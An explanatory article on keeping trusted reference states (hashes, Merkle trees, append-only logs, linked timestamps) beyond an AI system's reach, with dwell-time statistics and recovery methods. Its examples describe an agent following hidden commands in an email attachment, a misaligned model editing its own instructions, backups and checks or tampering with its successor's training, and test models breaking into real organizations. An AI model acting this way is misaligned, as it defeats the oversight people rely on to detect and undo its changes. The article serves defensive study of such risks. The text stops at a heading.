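# Trusted reference states older than an attack, and how to keep them beyond an AI system's reach

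## What a trusted reference state is and what it must satisfy

A trusted reference state is a stored record of a computer system's state at an earlier time, kept so that people can later check whether the system has changed or restore it. We call the record an *anchor* and use *capture* for both the act and the moment of recording it. An anchor may be a full copy of the system's files, which allows both checking and restoring, or a short fingerprint of them, which takes far less space but allows only checking.

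Anchors are a tool for protecting integrity in computer security. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an August 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, defines integrity as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorization and that people can verify every transformation of the data over its lifetime. It counts the undo button as an integrity feature, along with the reboot, which returns a computer to a known good state. The essay divides integrity into four kinds. Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of the data entering a system, and processing integrity concerns whether the system handles that data correctly. Storage integrity is the correctness of data at rest and in transit, and contextual integrity is whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. An anchor helps mainly with storage integrity. It can reveal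 that a file's contents have changed, but it can't help anyone judge whether an incoming email is honest.

Schneier and Ottenheimer expect integrity to matter more as AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, take over work from people, because a person sometimes notices that data are wrong, while an autonomous system may carry on and make the damage worse. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with advanced models, defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. The report applies this definition to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds), its training data, and the infrastructure that trains and runs it.

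### Compromise as a difference between two states

A simple formal model comes from Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders (2017), in *POWERALERT*, which describes a small external device for checking the memory of a computer that nobody trusts. Let $X^g$ be the known uncompromised state of the machine and $X^r$ its current state, each of them a list of values at numbered memory locations. A location $l$ counts as compromised exactly when

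$$X^g(l) \neq X^r(l),$$

and the machine counts as compromised when at least one location does. An integrity checker is then a function $f(X^g, X^r, L)$, where $L$ is the set of locations to inspect. It returns 1 if any location in $L$ is compromised and 0 otherwise.

A result of 0 covers only the locations in $L$. PowerAlert inspects a small random selection at random times, because checking everything continuously would use too much of the machine's resources, and relies on repetition to catch a compromise eventually. The result also depends on $X^g$. Fawaz and colleagues assume that the machine is uncompromised when the device is first set up and that the device has complete knowledge of the machine's normal state. If the attacker's code was already there at setup, it becomes part of $X^g$, and the function returns 0 for a corrupt machine from then on.

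The definition also treats every change as a compromise. That is reasonable for what PowerAlert inspects, the parts of an operating system's core that should stay constant while the machine runs, but it is too strict for most other things. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes an early integrity checker for Unix file systems and reports what its users found with it. Some found intruders, others found that a fellow administrator had updated files without telling anyone, and at least one found a failing disk. A mismatch with an anchor therefore establishes that something has changed since capture, but not whether the change was legitimate or whether the system was sound at capture.

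### The three parts of a check

Tripwire also shows the three parts of a check: an anchor, a measurement and a comparison. On its first run, the program records the attributes and a fingerprint of each chosen file in a database, which is the anchor. On later runs, it measures the files now on the disk by computing the same values again. It then compares the new values with the database and reports any files added, deleted or altered, ignoring the kinds of change that the administrator has marked as harmless.

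An attacker needs to defeat only one of the three parts: the reference state, the comparison or the measurement. Kim and Spafford warn that an intruder who can alter the database holding the reference state can subvert the whole scheme. The comparison is vulnerable if the intruder can replace the checking program or a utility it calls, so Kim and Spafford made Tripwire self-contained and tell administrators to make sure they run the protected original. The measurement is perhaps the easiest part to overlook. Fawaz and colleagues describe a memory redirection attack, in which the attacker keeps a clean copy of the original state and diverts every read to that copy. The check then gives the wrong result even though the reference state is genuine and the comparison is correct.

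When a machine assesses itself, a clean report may come from a clean machine or from a well-hidden intruder. Fawaz and colleagues liken such self-assessment to the liar's paradox, the puzzle of a speaker who says "I am lying", though the analogy is loose because, as they concede, an attacker has no reason to make a machine declare itself compromised. They conclude that a checker should be independent of the machine it checks and should rely on something the attacker cannot exploit. Their own design relies on the electric current that the processor draws, because extra computation to deceive the checker takes extra power.

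### Hashes, signatures, principals and roots of trust

The fingerprint in a modern check is a *hash*, a short value computed from data of any length. NIST, the US standards agency, calls a hash algorithm secure when nobody can feasibly find data that produces a given hash, or find two different pieces of data with the same hash; any change to the data will almost certainly change the hash. Ordinary checksums, designed to catch transmission errors, lack these properties. Kim and Spafford report that a workstation of their day took 0.42 seconds to find an altered version of the Unix login program with the same length and 16-bit checksum, and four hours to do the same for a 32-bit checksum.

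A hash involves no secret, so someone who can replace both a file and its recorded hash can make them match. A *digital signature* prevents this by using a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a corresponding public key, which the signer publishes. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that the signer typically hashes the data and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash; anyone can verify the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The protection lasts only as long as the private key stays secret. A valid signature is evidence of who vouched for the data, but the signer may have unknowingly vouched for bad data.

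Access to files depends on *principals*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal in its glossary as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. A user account is the usual example. If an AI agent runs under an employee's account, the computer applies the employee's permissions to whatever the agent does.

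Every check relies on a component that it cannot verify, called its *root of trust*. NIST's *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, cites an international standard that requires the component to behave as expected at all times, because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. PowerAlert's roots of trust include the external device, its random number generator and the measurement of electric current. Tripwire's include the protected database and program and, less obviously, the operating system through which the program reads the disk.

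### Six requirements and an office agent

A useful reference state must date from before the compromise began, and it must have been sound when it was captured. Its content must stay fixed, and it must be out of the suspect system's reach. It must also still be usable when someone needs it, and they must be able to compare it with the running system using a method that the system does not control.

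Suppose an office runs an AI agent that reads email and drafts documents. Its behaviour depends on three files: a weights file, an instruction file with the office's rules, and a memory file to which the agent adds notes as it works. On Monday morning an administrator copies all three to a removable disk, writes down their hashes and locks the disk away. On Wednesday the agent opens an attachment with commands hidden in the text, and follows them. It adds a rule to its instruction file to forward all contracts to an outside address, and a note to its memory file that management has approved the address. On Friday someone notices the forwarding.

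The administrator starts a separate, clean computer, reads the agent's files from there and compares them with Monday's. The weights match. The instruction file, which nobody in the office has edited all week, contains an extra line. The memory file differs in dozens of places, nearly all of them ordinary notes, and the administrator has to read through them to find the false one. Restoring Monday's instruction and memory files removes the attack but also deletes the week's notes.

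If the capture had taken place on Thursday instead, the copies would already contain the forwarding rule. Friday's comparison would then find no difference in the instruction file, and restoring that file from them would reinstall the attack. For this reason, Red Hat's *Chapter 11. Tripwire*, a section of a Linux manual, says to generate the baseline before the system is at risk of intrusion. The dwell time, the interval between an attack's onset and its detection, is two days in the office example but can be far longer. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers slipped malicious code into a company's software and reached 18,000 customers. Schneier and Ottenheimer put the dwell time at 14 months, so even an anchor captured a year before the discovery would have come too late.

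A Monday capture can also fail if the weights file already contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, because somebody had poisoned the model's training data months before the office installed it. Every later check would match with the backdoor still in place. Linux Journal's *Intrusion Detection for the Masses* says running an integrity checker is wasted effort unless the database was first built on a clean system. Kim and Spafford recommend loading a clean distribution of the operating system onto a machine with no network connection and no other users, then building the database before anyone else can log in. For weights there is no equally simple way to ensure a clean start, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that tests of a model's responses alone would uncover a backdoor. The poisoning could be called an earlier start to the attack, but it needs a different remedy.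 An older copy helps when the capture came too late, but not when the defect came from training, because every copy of the finished model has it.

The third requirement can fail even if no attacker touches the anchor. If the administrator's backup program overwrites the same three files every night and nobody has recorded Monday's hashes, then by Friday the folder labelled "Monday" holds Thursday night's versions, and nothing in it shows that they changed. An anchor has to identify one exact content so that any substitution can be detected. A weak checksum also fails this requirement, because an altered file can match it.

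If Monday's copies are intact but sit in a shared folder that the agent's account can write to, the agent can add the forwarding rule to the copy as well on Wednesday and replace the recorded hash, or simply delete the folder. A system's *reach* is everything it can alter, directly or through credentials, other software or people. Here it would include a backup service whose password is in an old email, and a colleague who will refresh the backup if the agent asks. Kim and Spafford recommend read-only media. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, place backups under a different principal from the agent's. In their experiments, these backups survived attempts to destroy them under the agent's own principal and reversed every corruption they tested, although someone still had to choose which backup to trust.

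Even with the disk locked away, the administrator might spoil the check by asking the agent to hash its own files, because a compromised agent can return Monday's values. Running the checker on the agent's machine is hardly better if the agent has administrator rights there, because it could redirect the checker's reads. An accurate reading of the disk may still miss tampering, since the program in memory may have loaded different contents before the file on disk was restored. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want operators to check periodically that the weights a model is running on match reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They note that this does not work for training, where the weights change too often for a stable reference hash to exist.

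Last, suppose the administrator kept only the hashes. On Friday the hashes prove that the instruction file has changed, but they don't show which line changed and can't be used to restore the file. A full copy can't be restored either if the disk has failed or nobody remembers the password. Anchors also become less useful as legitimate changes accumulate, because each check reports more harmless differences. Kim and Spafford found that administrators counted the ability to update the database among Tripwire's most important features. They also warned against automating updates too far, because an intruder's change can be accepted along with the legitimate ones. Every update is in effect a new capture, so somebody has to establish again that the system was sound at that moment.

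### When the suspect is an AI system

Kim and Spafford had in mind an intruder who starts outside the system and has to gain the right to alter files, but an AI agent often has that right from the start. Chen and colleagues study agents that run on a user's own machine and keep what they call self-state: the memory, instructions and configuration that an agent reads and that shape its later behaviour. Such an agent has to write to some of this material to do its job. After a compromise it writes with the same permissions, so a malicious write may involve the same principal, operation and file as a legitimate one. Access controls that blocked the first would then block the second too. A trusted reference state is therefore more valuable, because it can be used to undo writes that access controls allow, but it is also harder to use, because legitimate work changes the file too.

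Chen and colleagues assume that the agent has no write access to the monitoring and backup systems, and they exclude attackers who control both the agent and its defences. An office that gives its agent a command line, a mailbox and the passwords to its cloud accounts may not meet the assumption about write access, even if the backup folder's permissions block the agent from writing to it.

An AI system may also help build the infrastructure around it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that AI companies already use their models to write code and that many aim to automate AI research itself, which would give a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions) many opportunities to tamper with its successor's training. They judged that the models of the time probably lacked the ability to do this and that later ones might soon have it. Simpler work can also put an anchor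 at risk. If the office agent wrote the script that makes the Monday copies, or the program that compares them, the anchor is within its reach even before the capture takes place.

In the office example the agent was the victim of an attack, but an AI system can also carry one out. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as attackers alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organizations. Suppose Wednesday's attachment contained no hidden commands and the model added the forwarding rule to pursue a goal of its own. Restoring the instruction and memory files would then put the same model back to work with the same goal, and the matching hash of the weights file would confirm only that it is the same model. The administrator would need different weights, either from before the goal arose or from another source. The administrator could not determine from Friday's comparison alone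 whether hidden commands or the model's own goal led to the change, because the changed lines would be identical either way.

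## Showing that a reference is older than the compromise

A reference copy must be older than the onset of the compromise. The newest copy from before detection preserves the most work, but it may already contain the attack if it was captured during the dwell time between onset and detection. In the office example, the attack began on Wednesday, so a Thursday copy may contain it, but on Friday morning nobody in the office knows the onset date.

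Let $a$ be the age of an anchor at detection and $D$ the dwell time. The capture came before the onset exactly when $D < a$. Call such an anchor clean, in the narrow sense that it cannot contain this particular compromise; it may still have other faults. Responders rarely know $D$, so they have to work with a probability:

$$P(\text{clean}) = P(D < a).$$

### How old a copy has to be

The simplest model gives the defenders the same chance of noticing an intruder on every day, however long the intruder has already been there. Dwell times then follow an exponential distribution, and with a median of $m$ days the chance becomes

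$$P(D < a) = 1 - 2^{-a/m}.$$

If the median is 14 days, a two-week-old copy has an even chance of being clean, and a four-week-old copy has a 75% chance. For 95% confidence, $2^{-a/14}$ has to fall to 0.05, which gives $a = 14 \log_2 20 \approx 60.5$, so the copy must be about 61 days old. For 99% confidence, it must be about 93 days old. Every additional 14 days of age halves the remaining risk, so an organization that kept three months of copies would seem to have little to worry about.

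Real dwell times are less forgiving. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business, gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, the same as in the illustration. The median was 416 days in 2011, fell to 10 in 2023 and has risen since. The figures come from targeted attacks that the firm's consultants investigated during 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work. The report also gives the spread around the median, which the exponential model gets badly wrong:

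| Time since onset | Exponential, median 14 days | Lognormal, median 14 days | Mandiant, 2025 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected within 1 week | 29% | 37% | 41.5% |
| Within 30 days | 77% | 64% | 61.6% |
| Within 6 months | over 99.9% | 89% | 88.3% |
| Within 1 year | over 99.9% | 94% | 93.9% |

Each percentage is also the chance that a copy of that age is clean. Under the exponential model, about one intrusion in 8,000 lasts longer than six months, but nearly 12% of Mandiant's cases did.

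A distribution with so many extreme values has a heavy tail. The lognormal column shows one, in which the logarithm of the dwell time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.1, chosen to match the later rows. It has the same median as the exponential, but 95% confidence requires a copy about 443 days old. A 61-day-old copy, which is 95% safe under the exponential, has only about a 76% chance of being clean. The curve is a rough fit and puts too many cases beyond five years. Even without the curve, no copy younger than a year could reach 95% confidence, because about 6% of the investigated intrusions had lasted more than a year.

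The tail is heavy partly because the data combine very different intruders. In 14% of cases the attackers announced themselves, typically with a ransom note, and their median dwell time was seven days. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Korean IT workers, who had obtained jobs under false or stolen identities. Dwell time also varied with who discovered the intrusion. Mandiant found a median of 9 days when the organization did and 25 when an outsider, such as the police, notified it. Responders who know which kind of case they have should use the figures for that kind. With a median of 122 days, even the lenient exponential model requires a copy 527 days old.

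All these figures probably make old copies look safer than they are. The survey includes only detected intrusions, so it misses the best-hidden ones. It also excludes attacks on organizations that never called in Mandiant, and ordinary untargeted infections. Dwell time is measured from the first evidence of malicious activity, so if the earliest evidence has disappeared, the measured time is too short. The figures also don't describe AI systems as intruders. Mandiant reports that attackers increasingly used AI, but does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from it.

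### How long to keep copies

A copy of the right age is useful only if it still exists. Suppose an organization captures a copy every $g$ days and needs $r$ days after detection to halt the routine deletion of old ones. If $q$ is the dwell time that 95% of intrusions stay below, the organization has to keep each copy for at least

$$q + g + r$$

days. The $g$ is there because the last clean capture may have taken place almost a full interval before the onset, and the $r$ because clean copies can expire while the investigation is getting under way. With weekly captures and three days to halt deletion, the exponential illustration gives 71 days and the lognormal one 453.

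This calculation treats the dwell time as random, but an attacker can choose it. If copies expire after 90 days, an intruder who plants a change and does nothing conspicuous for 91 days leaves the organization with no clean copy, and $P(\text{clean})$ is zero whatever the survey figures are. The attacker only needs to know the retention period, which may be in a configuration file, an internal manual or the default settings of storage that keeps old versions automatically. An AI agent that helps administer the backups has probably read the period already.

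An attacker who waits does risk being detected. In the exponential model, used again as an illustration, an intruder with a median dwell time of 14 days has about a 1% chance of staying hidden for 90 days, while one with a median of 122 days has a 60% chance. If the organization extends retention to a year, the second intruder's chance of staying hidden that long is 13%. The true chances are probably higher, because a dormant intruder does little that anyone could notice.

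An attacker can wait out any fixed retention period, however long, so it is safer to thin out old copies without ever deleting all of them. An organization might keep daily copies for a month, monthly copies for a year and one copy from each year indefinitely. The disadvantage is that older copies are further apart. If the compromise began three years ago, the most recent clean copy may predate it by almost a year, and restoring that copy would lose the work done in between.

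### AI agents that nobody noticed

The first public cases of AI agents breaking into outside organizations by mistake also involved delays of months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three of its Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Each model was taking a security test that required breaking into a fictional target and retrieving hidden information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

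The earliest incidents took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organizations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. An organization entered in April would have learned of the intrusion roughly three to four months later, and only because the intruding model's developer contacted it. Its backups from May and June would date from after the intrusion began, even though they were made weeks before the discovery.

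An attack may be far shorter than the dwell time. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Mandiant's definition of dwell time counts the days an attacker is present, but the interval that matters for choosing an anchor continues after the attacker has left, because whatever the attacker changed stays in every later copy until somebody finds it.

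Three incidents are too few to estimate a distribution of dwell times. Anthropic also reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that it found no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. The models had no apparent reason to hide from the victims. A system that did try to hide would probably be at least as hard to find.

### Estimating the onset from outside evidence

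Anthropic could identify these intrusions because it held transcripts of the test runs outside the systems that the models had entered. Investigators of other intrusions also look for evidence stored elsewhere, because an intruder who controls a machine controls much of the evidence on it. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who clear a machine's logs and disguise when they modified files. It recommends forwarding logs to a central store immediately, so that they survive a compromise of the machine that produced them, and raising an alarm when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. The time at which the logs stopped may also help to date the intrusion.

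Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that routers and similar network devices have little storage and cannot run the usual security software, so investigators find few traces of an intruder on them. Investigators then rely more on records from neighbouring machines, which help only if they go back far enough. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, had an average dwell time of 393 days, while organizations commonly keep logs for 90 days. Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year.

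Whatever its source, such evidence establishes only the latest date on which the compromise could have begun. A malicious login on 3 March shows that the compromise had begun by then. The absence of earlier malicious logins is much weaker evidence that it began no earlier, since the intruder may have used a route that nobody logged. If the logs go back 90 days and the intruder already appears in the earliest ones, responders learn only that the dwell time was at least 90 days.

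They also need to look for the first intruder, who may not be the one they caught. Mandiant found that the most common way in for ransomware attackers was an earlier compromise by somebody else, at 30%. In such cases, one group breaks in and installs tools that a second group can use later. Restoring a copy captured between the first group's arrival and the second group's attack would also restore those tools, which attackers could use to get back in.

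### Bisection through stored copies

The stored copies can also help show when the compromise began. Suppose an organization has 256 daily copies, numbered from oldest to newest, and knows that the newest is infected. It can test any copy for infection, for instance by searching for the forwarding rule. If an infection, once present, stays in every later copy, the organization can find the first infected copy by bisection. It starts by testing copy 128. If that copy is infected, the first infected copy is somewhere from 1 to 128, and if it is clean, somewhere from 129 to 256. The next test goes in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Each test halves the number of possibilities, so eight tests are always enough, since $2^8 = 256$. Doubling the number of copies adds only one more test.

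Say the first infected copy is number 40. With a perfect test, the search finds infections in copies 128 and 64, a clean copy at 32, infections at 48 and 40, and clean copies at 36, 38 and 39. Copy 39 becomes the recovery point, the stored state that the organization restores.

If the test misses the infection in copy 128, the search moves to copies 129 to 256 and never returns to older ones. The remaining seven tests all correctly find an infection, so their results don't reveal the mistake, and the search identifies copy 129 as the first infected one. The organization then restores copy 128, which it captured 88 days after the infection first appeared in a copy.

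Any missed infection during the search has this effect. A "clean" verdict rules out every older copy as the place where the infection began, so if the verdict is wrong, the recovery point is infected. Suppose that the test misses each infected copy with probability $f$, independently of the others, that it never flags a clean one, and that the first infected copy is equally likely to be any of the 256. The chance that all eight steps go right is then

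$$\left(1 - \frac{f}{2}\right)^8,$$

because on average half of the tests fall on infected copies. A test that misses 10% of infections leads to an infected recovery point about a third of the time. The search does worst against the longest dwell times: if even the oldest copy is infected, all eight tests fall on infected copies, and the chance of getting through them without a miss is only 43%.

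If tests take little effort, the organization can test every copy instead of bisecting, then restore one from before the earliest infection found. Under the same assumptions, a test with a 10% miss rate would find the infection in copy 40 nine times out of ten, and in copy 40 or 41 ninety-nine times out of a hundred, so a margin of a few days covers nearly all the remaining error. Repeating each test during a bisection also helps, but only when the misses are independent. A scanner that doesn't recognize a piece of malicious code will miss it on every run and in every copy.

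A more basic difficulty is that the test may detect only a late symptom. An intruder might have stolen a password in January and added the forwarding rule in March. Even a perfect search for the rule would then select a copy from February, when the intruder already had the password. Finding a clean copy is even harder for model weights, given Banerjee and Aarne's doubt that tests of a model's responses would reveal a backdoor. If a test misses every infection, bisection will select the second-newest copy.

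### Counting from first write access

Outside evidence and bisection both give a latest possible onset. When the suspect is an AI system, there is often a firm earliest possible onset too, which is when the system first became able to change the thing in question. An anchor from before then can't contain the system's tampering, so no assumption about dwell times is needed. The conservative rule is therefore to date the compromise from the system's first write access rather than from its first known misdeed.

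The argument for the rule is that an AI agent with write permission doesn't need to break in, so investigators cannot date the compromise from a break-in, and the known misdeed may be only the first one that somebody recognized. But people outside the agent's control can record when it was granted access.

For the office agent, how old the reference must be depends on what caused Wednesday's change. If hidden commands in the attachment caused it, the mail server's record of the attachment's arrival shows when the compromise began, and Monday's copy is clean. If the model was pursuing a goal of its own, it might have made other changes at any time since the office installed it, and the administrator would need copies from before the installation. Friday's comparison can't show which explanation is right, so under the conservative rule the administrator assumes the worse one until there is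 evidence against it.

An AI system's first write access has to include indirect access. A chatbot with no permissions can still influence a program if employees paste its suggestions into the code. In that case, the relevant date is when they first did so.

The rule becomes harder to apply as people hand over more work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the clearest figures. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its main codebase. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%, and by May 2026 it was more than 80%. These are the company's own numbers, and they depend on how the code is counted. The May figure covers lines merged into production that the company can attribute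 to Claude, and Anthropic considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps. Estimates of 90% or more by the company's leadership also include scripts and experimental code.

Suppose the company had come to suspect Claude in May 2026 and had restored its code from January 2025. It would have lost about sixteen months of work, including everything that people wrote in that time. Recent months would account for the most lost code, because the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic cautions that line counts overstate the gain in productivity. The losses would include more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce a class of errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

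Even January 2025 would be too late on a strict reading, because the share was already in the low single digits. Anthropic says its staff had been copying short pieces of chatbot-written code into their editors since 2023.

Deleting only Claude's lines would not be enough, because code that people wrote later may depend on them and the record of which lines Claude wrote is incomplete. The company also cannot exempt code just because it passed review. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged, and its approval is not independent evidence if Claude is the suspect. Human reviewers are independent, but Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

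Few organizations would accept a rollback of this size on suspicion alone, but a copy from before first access is useful even without a rollback. Comparing it with the present code gives a list of every change since, and any tampering still in the code must be on that list. The list would be enormous in Anthropic's case. For a component that the AI system has rarely changed, such as the program that checks signatures, it could be short enough for people to read in full.

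Organizations can also reduce this loss in advance. If they capture an anchor immediately before each new grant of write access and keep it indefinitely, the conservative recovery point is as recent as the rule allows. Narrow permissions help further because the cutoff is set separately for each component, so later anchors remain usable for any component the agent has never been able to change.

When a model is replaced, the period of possible compromise starts with the new model's first access, on the day of the replacement, only if the suspicion concerns the new model alone. If the old model wrote some of the code that trained its successor, its tampering could persist through the new model, so the period has to start from the old model's first access.

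## Fixing a reference's content and date with hashes, signatures and logs

Choosing a copy from before the compromise works only if the copy's date is true and nobody has changed its content since. A file's timestamp is poor evidence of its date, because anyone who can write to the file can usually reset the timestamp. An AI agent that administers the backups could edit Monday's copy on Thursday and set the date back to Monday. To rule this out, an administrator can compute a short value, called a hash, from the whole reference when capturing it, then publish the hash or give it to people whose records the agent can't alter.

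### A tree of hashes

Suppose the office agent's weights are in files 1 to 6, its instructions in file 7 and its memory in file 8. The administrator could publish all eight hashes, but a large system may have millions of files. A *Merkle tree* reduces any number of hashes to one.

Let $H$ be the hash function, let $\|$ mean joining two values end to end, and let $h_i$ be the hash of file $i$. The administrator joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results:

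$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \quad h_{56} = H(h_5 \| h_6), \quad h_{78} = H(h_7 \| h_8)$$

$$h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}), \quad h_{5678} = H(h_{56} \| h_{78})$$

$$r = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678})$$

The last value, $r$, is the root. Changing any file changes its hash and every value above that hash, including the root. With a common hash function such as SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes however large the files are.

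Suppose an outside investigator has only the published root, and the administrator wants to prove that an instruction file belonged to Monday's set. He gives her the file and three hashes: $h_8$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{1234}$. She hashes the file to get $h_7$, combines it with $h_8$ to get $h_{78}$, combines $h_{56}$ with that to get $h_{5678}$, and combines $h_{1234}$ with that to get a root. If it matches the published root, the file was in the set. She doesn't have to trust the administrator or see the other seven files, because a false proof would require two different pieces of data with the same hash.

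The three hashes are an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the number of files adds one hash to the proof, so a million files, just under $2^{20}$, need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof covers only the file being checked. To learn whether anything else has changed, the administrator has to hash all the current files and rebuild the tree. If he kept Monday's intermediate hashes, he can then compare the two trees from the top down and follow the mismatches to the altered files.

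The hash of the 64-byte string $h_7 \| h_8$ is $h_{78}$, which is in the tree, so an attacker could pass that string off as a ninth file. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, prevents this by putting one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them. This standard, RFC 9162, describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It replaced the IETF's *Certificate Transparency*, RFC 6962.

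### Logs that can only grow

An office that captures a reference every week accumulates a series of roots, and it needs to preserve their order as well as their content. It can enter them in an append-only log, where people can add entries but nobody can change earlier ones unnoticed. In the older design, a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one. Altering an old entry breaks every later link, but a checker has to read all the entries in between to find the break.

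In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach use a tree instead of a hash chain. Proving that an event is in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, while their prototype returned a 3 KB proof. They also show how to produce a proof that a log has only been appended to, known in the certificate standards as a *consistency proof*.

Take a log with six entries, whose root an auditor has noted as

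$$r_6 = H(h_{1234} \| h_{56}).$$

The operator adds two entries, and the new root is

$$r_8 = H\big(h_{1234} \| H(h_{56} \| h_{78})\big).$$

The operator now sends the auditor $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. She recomputes the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had replaced entry 3 in the meantime, $h_{1234}$ would have changed, and no set of hashes could produce both roots. Laurie and colleagues put the upper limit for a log of $n$ entries at $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or 21 for a million entries.

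These proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can alter it undetected. Their design therefore has users pass each signed root to auditors immediately, and assumes at least one auditor is honest. The operator can still destroy the log, because the design detects tampering but does not prevent it.

### Signed and linked timestamps

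A log establishes the order of its entries, and a timestamping service can attach dates to them. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) describe such a service, modelled on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. The service receives the hash of a document, adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. It never sees the document and needs no archive, since anyone can check its signature. RFC 3161, an internet standard, sets out a format for signed timestamps of this kind. However, a dishonest service, or a thief who has its key, can sign any date.

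Haber and Stornetta's remedy is to link the timestamps. For the $n$th request, the service signs the certificate

$$C_n = (n,\ t_n,\ \mathrm{id}_n,\ y_n,\ L_n),$$

where $t_n$ is the time, $\mathrm{id}_n$ identifies the client and $y_n$ is the hash of the document. The linking information comes from the previous request:

$$L_n = \big(t_{n-1},\ \mathrm{id}_{n-1},\ y_{n-1},\ H(L_{n-1})\big).$$

The service also tells the client who made the next request. It cannot postdate a document, because the certificate would have to contain hashes that nobody has submitted yet. It also cannot backdate one, because the certificates issued just after the false date would have to contain the document's hash, and clients already hold those certificates. Anyone who doubts a timestamp can ask the next client for that client's certificate, and continue along the chain. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the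 only possible fraud was to make a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

In *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, Just describes an easier way for a timestamping service to backdate a document. A client who is colluding with the service regularly submits meaningless documents, including one in January. In June the service writes a certificate for a new document, dates it January and links it to the certificate issued just before the one for January's meaningless document. The owner of that earlier certificate truthfully confirms that the colluding client came next. The service then links later requests to the false certificate, so the forward check succeeds too. This splits the chain into two branches without breaking the hash function. According to Just, the fraud fails if a challenger comparing the order of two documents insists on a path of links between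 them, because no such path joins the branches.

Publication also limits this fraud. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, combine many documents' hashes in a tree and propose printing the root in a newspaper, which many libraries keep on microfilm. If the service prints a root every week, the hash of a document dated January must connect through the tree to a root printed in January, and the June forgery's hash can't. A dishonest service can then backdate a document by about a week at most. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Surety's *Our Technology* describes publishing a weekly summary value in The New York Times. To alter a printed value, an AI system would have to change paper copies in thousands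 of places.

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. A random-looking calculation on the document's hash picks which $k$ members of a large group must sign the date. The client can't choose these witnesses, but can try slightly different documents until the calculation picks only dishonest members. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the group is dishonest, this takes $\varepsilon^{-k}$ tries on average. With half the group dishonest and 80 witnesses, that is $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$ tries. With 90% dishonest, the same protection requires about 530 witnesses. These figures hold only if members are separate parties. An AI system that could register thousands of members would have to be counted as a very large dishonest fraction.

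### The limits of a timestamp

A timestamp shows that data existed by a certain date. The data may be much older, so Haber and Stornetta say to treat a timestamp in general only as evidence against backdating. An anchor has to be older than the attack, so it does no harm if the data is older than its timestamp. For example, if Tuesday's newspaper printed the hash of the office's files, the files existed before Wednesday's attack.

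Some checks need the opposite assurance, such as that a report about a machine is new, not a recording from before the attack. Bayer and colleagues state the general principle that a document can be shown to have been created after some moment by including something in it that nobody could have predicted before then. A random number the investigator has just chosen would work.

A timestamp also doesn't establish that a system was using the data at the time. Suppose the office agent had planned its attack in advance. On Monday it could have obtained timestamps for two instruction files, the genuine one and one with the forwarding rule, and kept both. On Friday it could present the second, with its valid Monday timestamp, as proof that the rule had always been there. The office can defend against this by timestamping captures only through a log, making a single numbered entry per capture from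 an account the agent can't use, and rejecting timestamps from anywhere else.

Nor does a date say anything about soundness: a timestamp on backdoored weights would be just as valid.

### Logging keys that change after every entry

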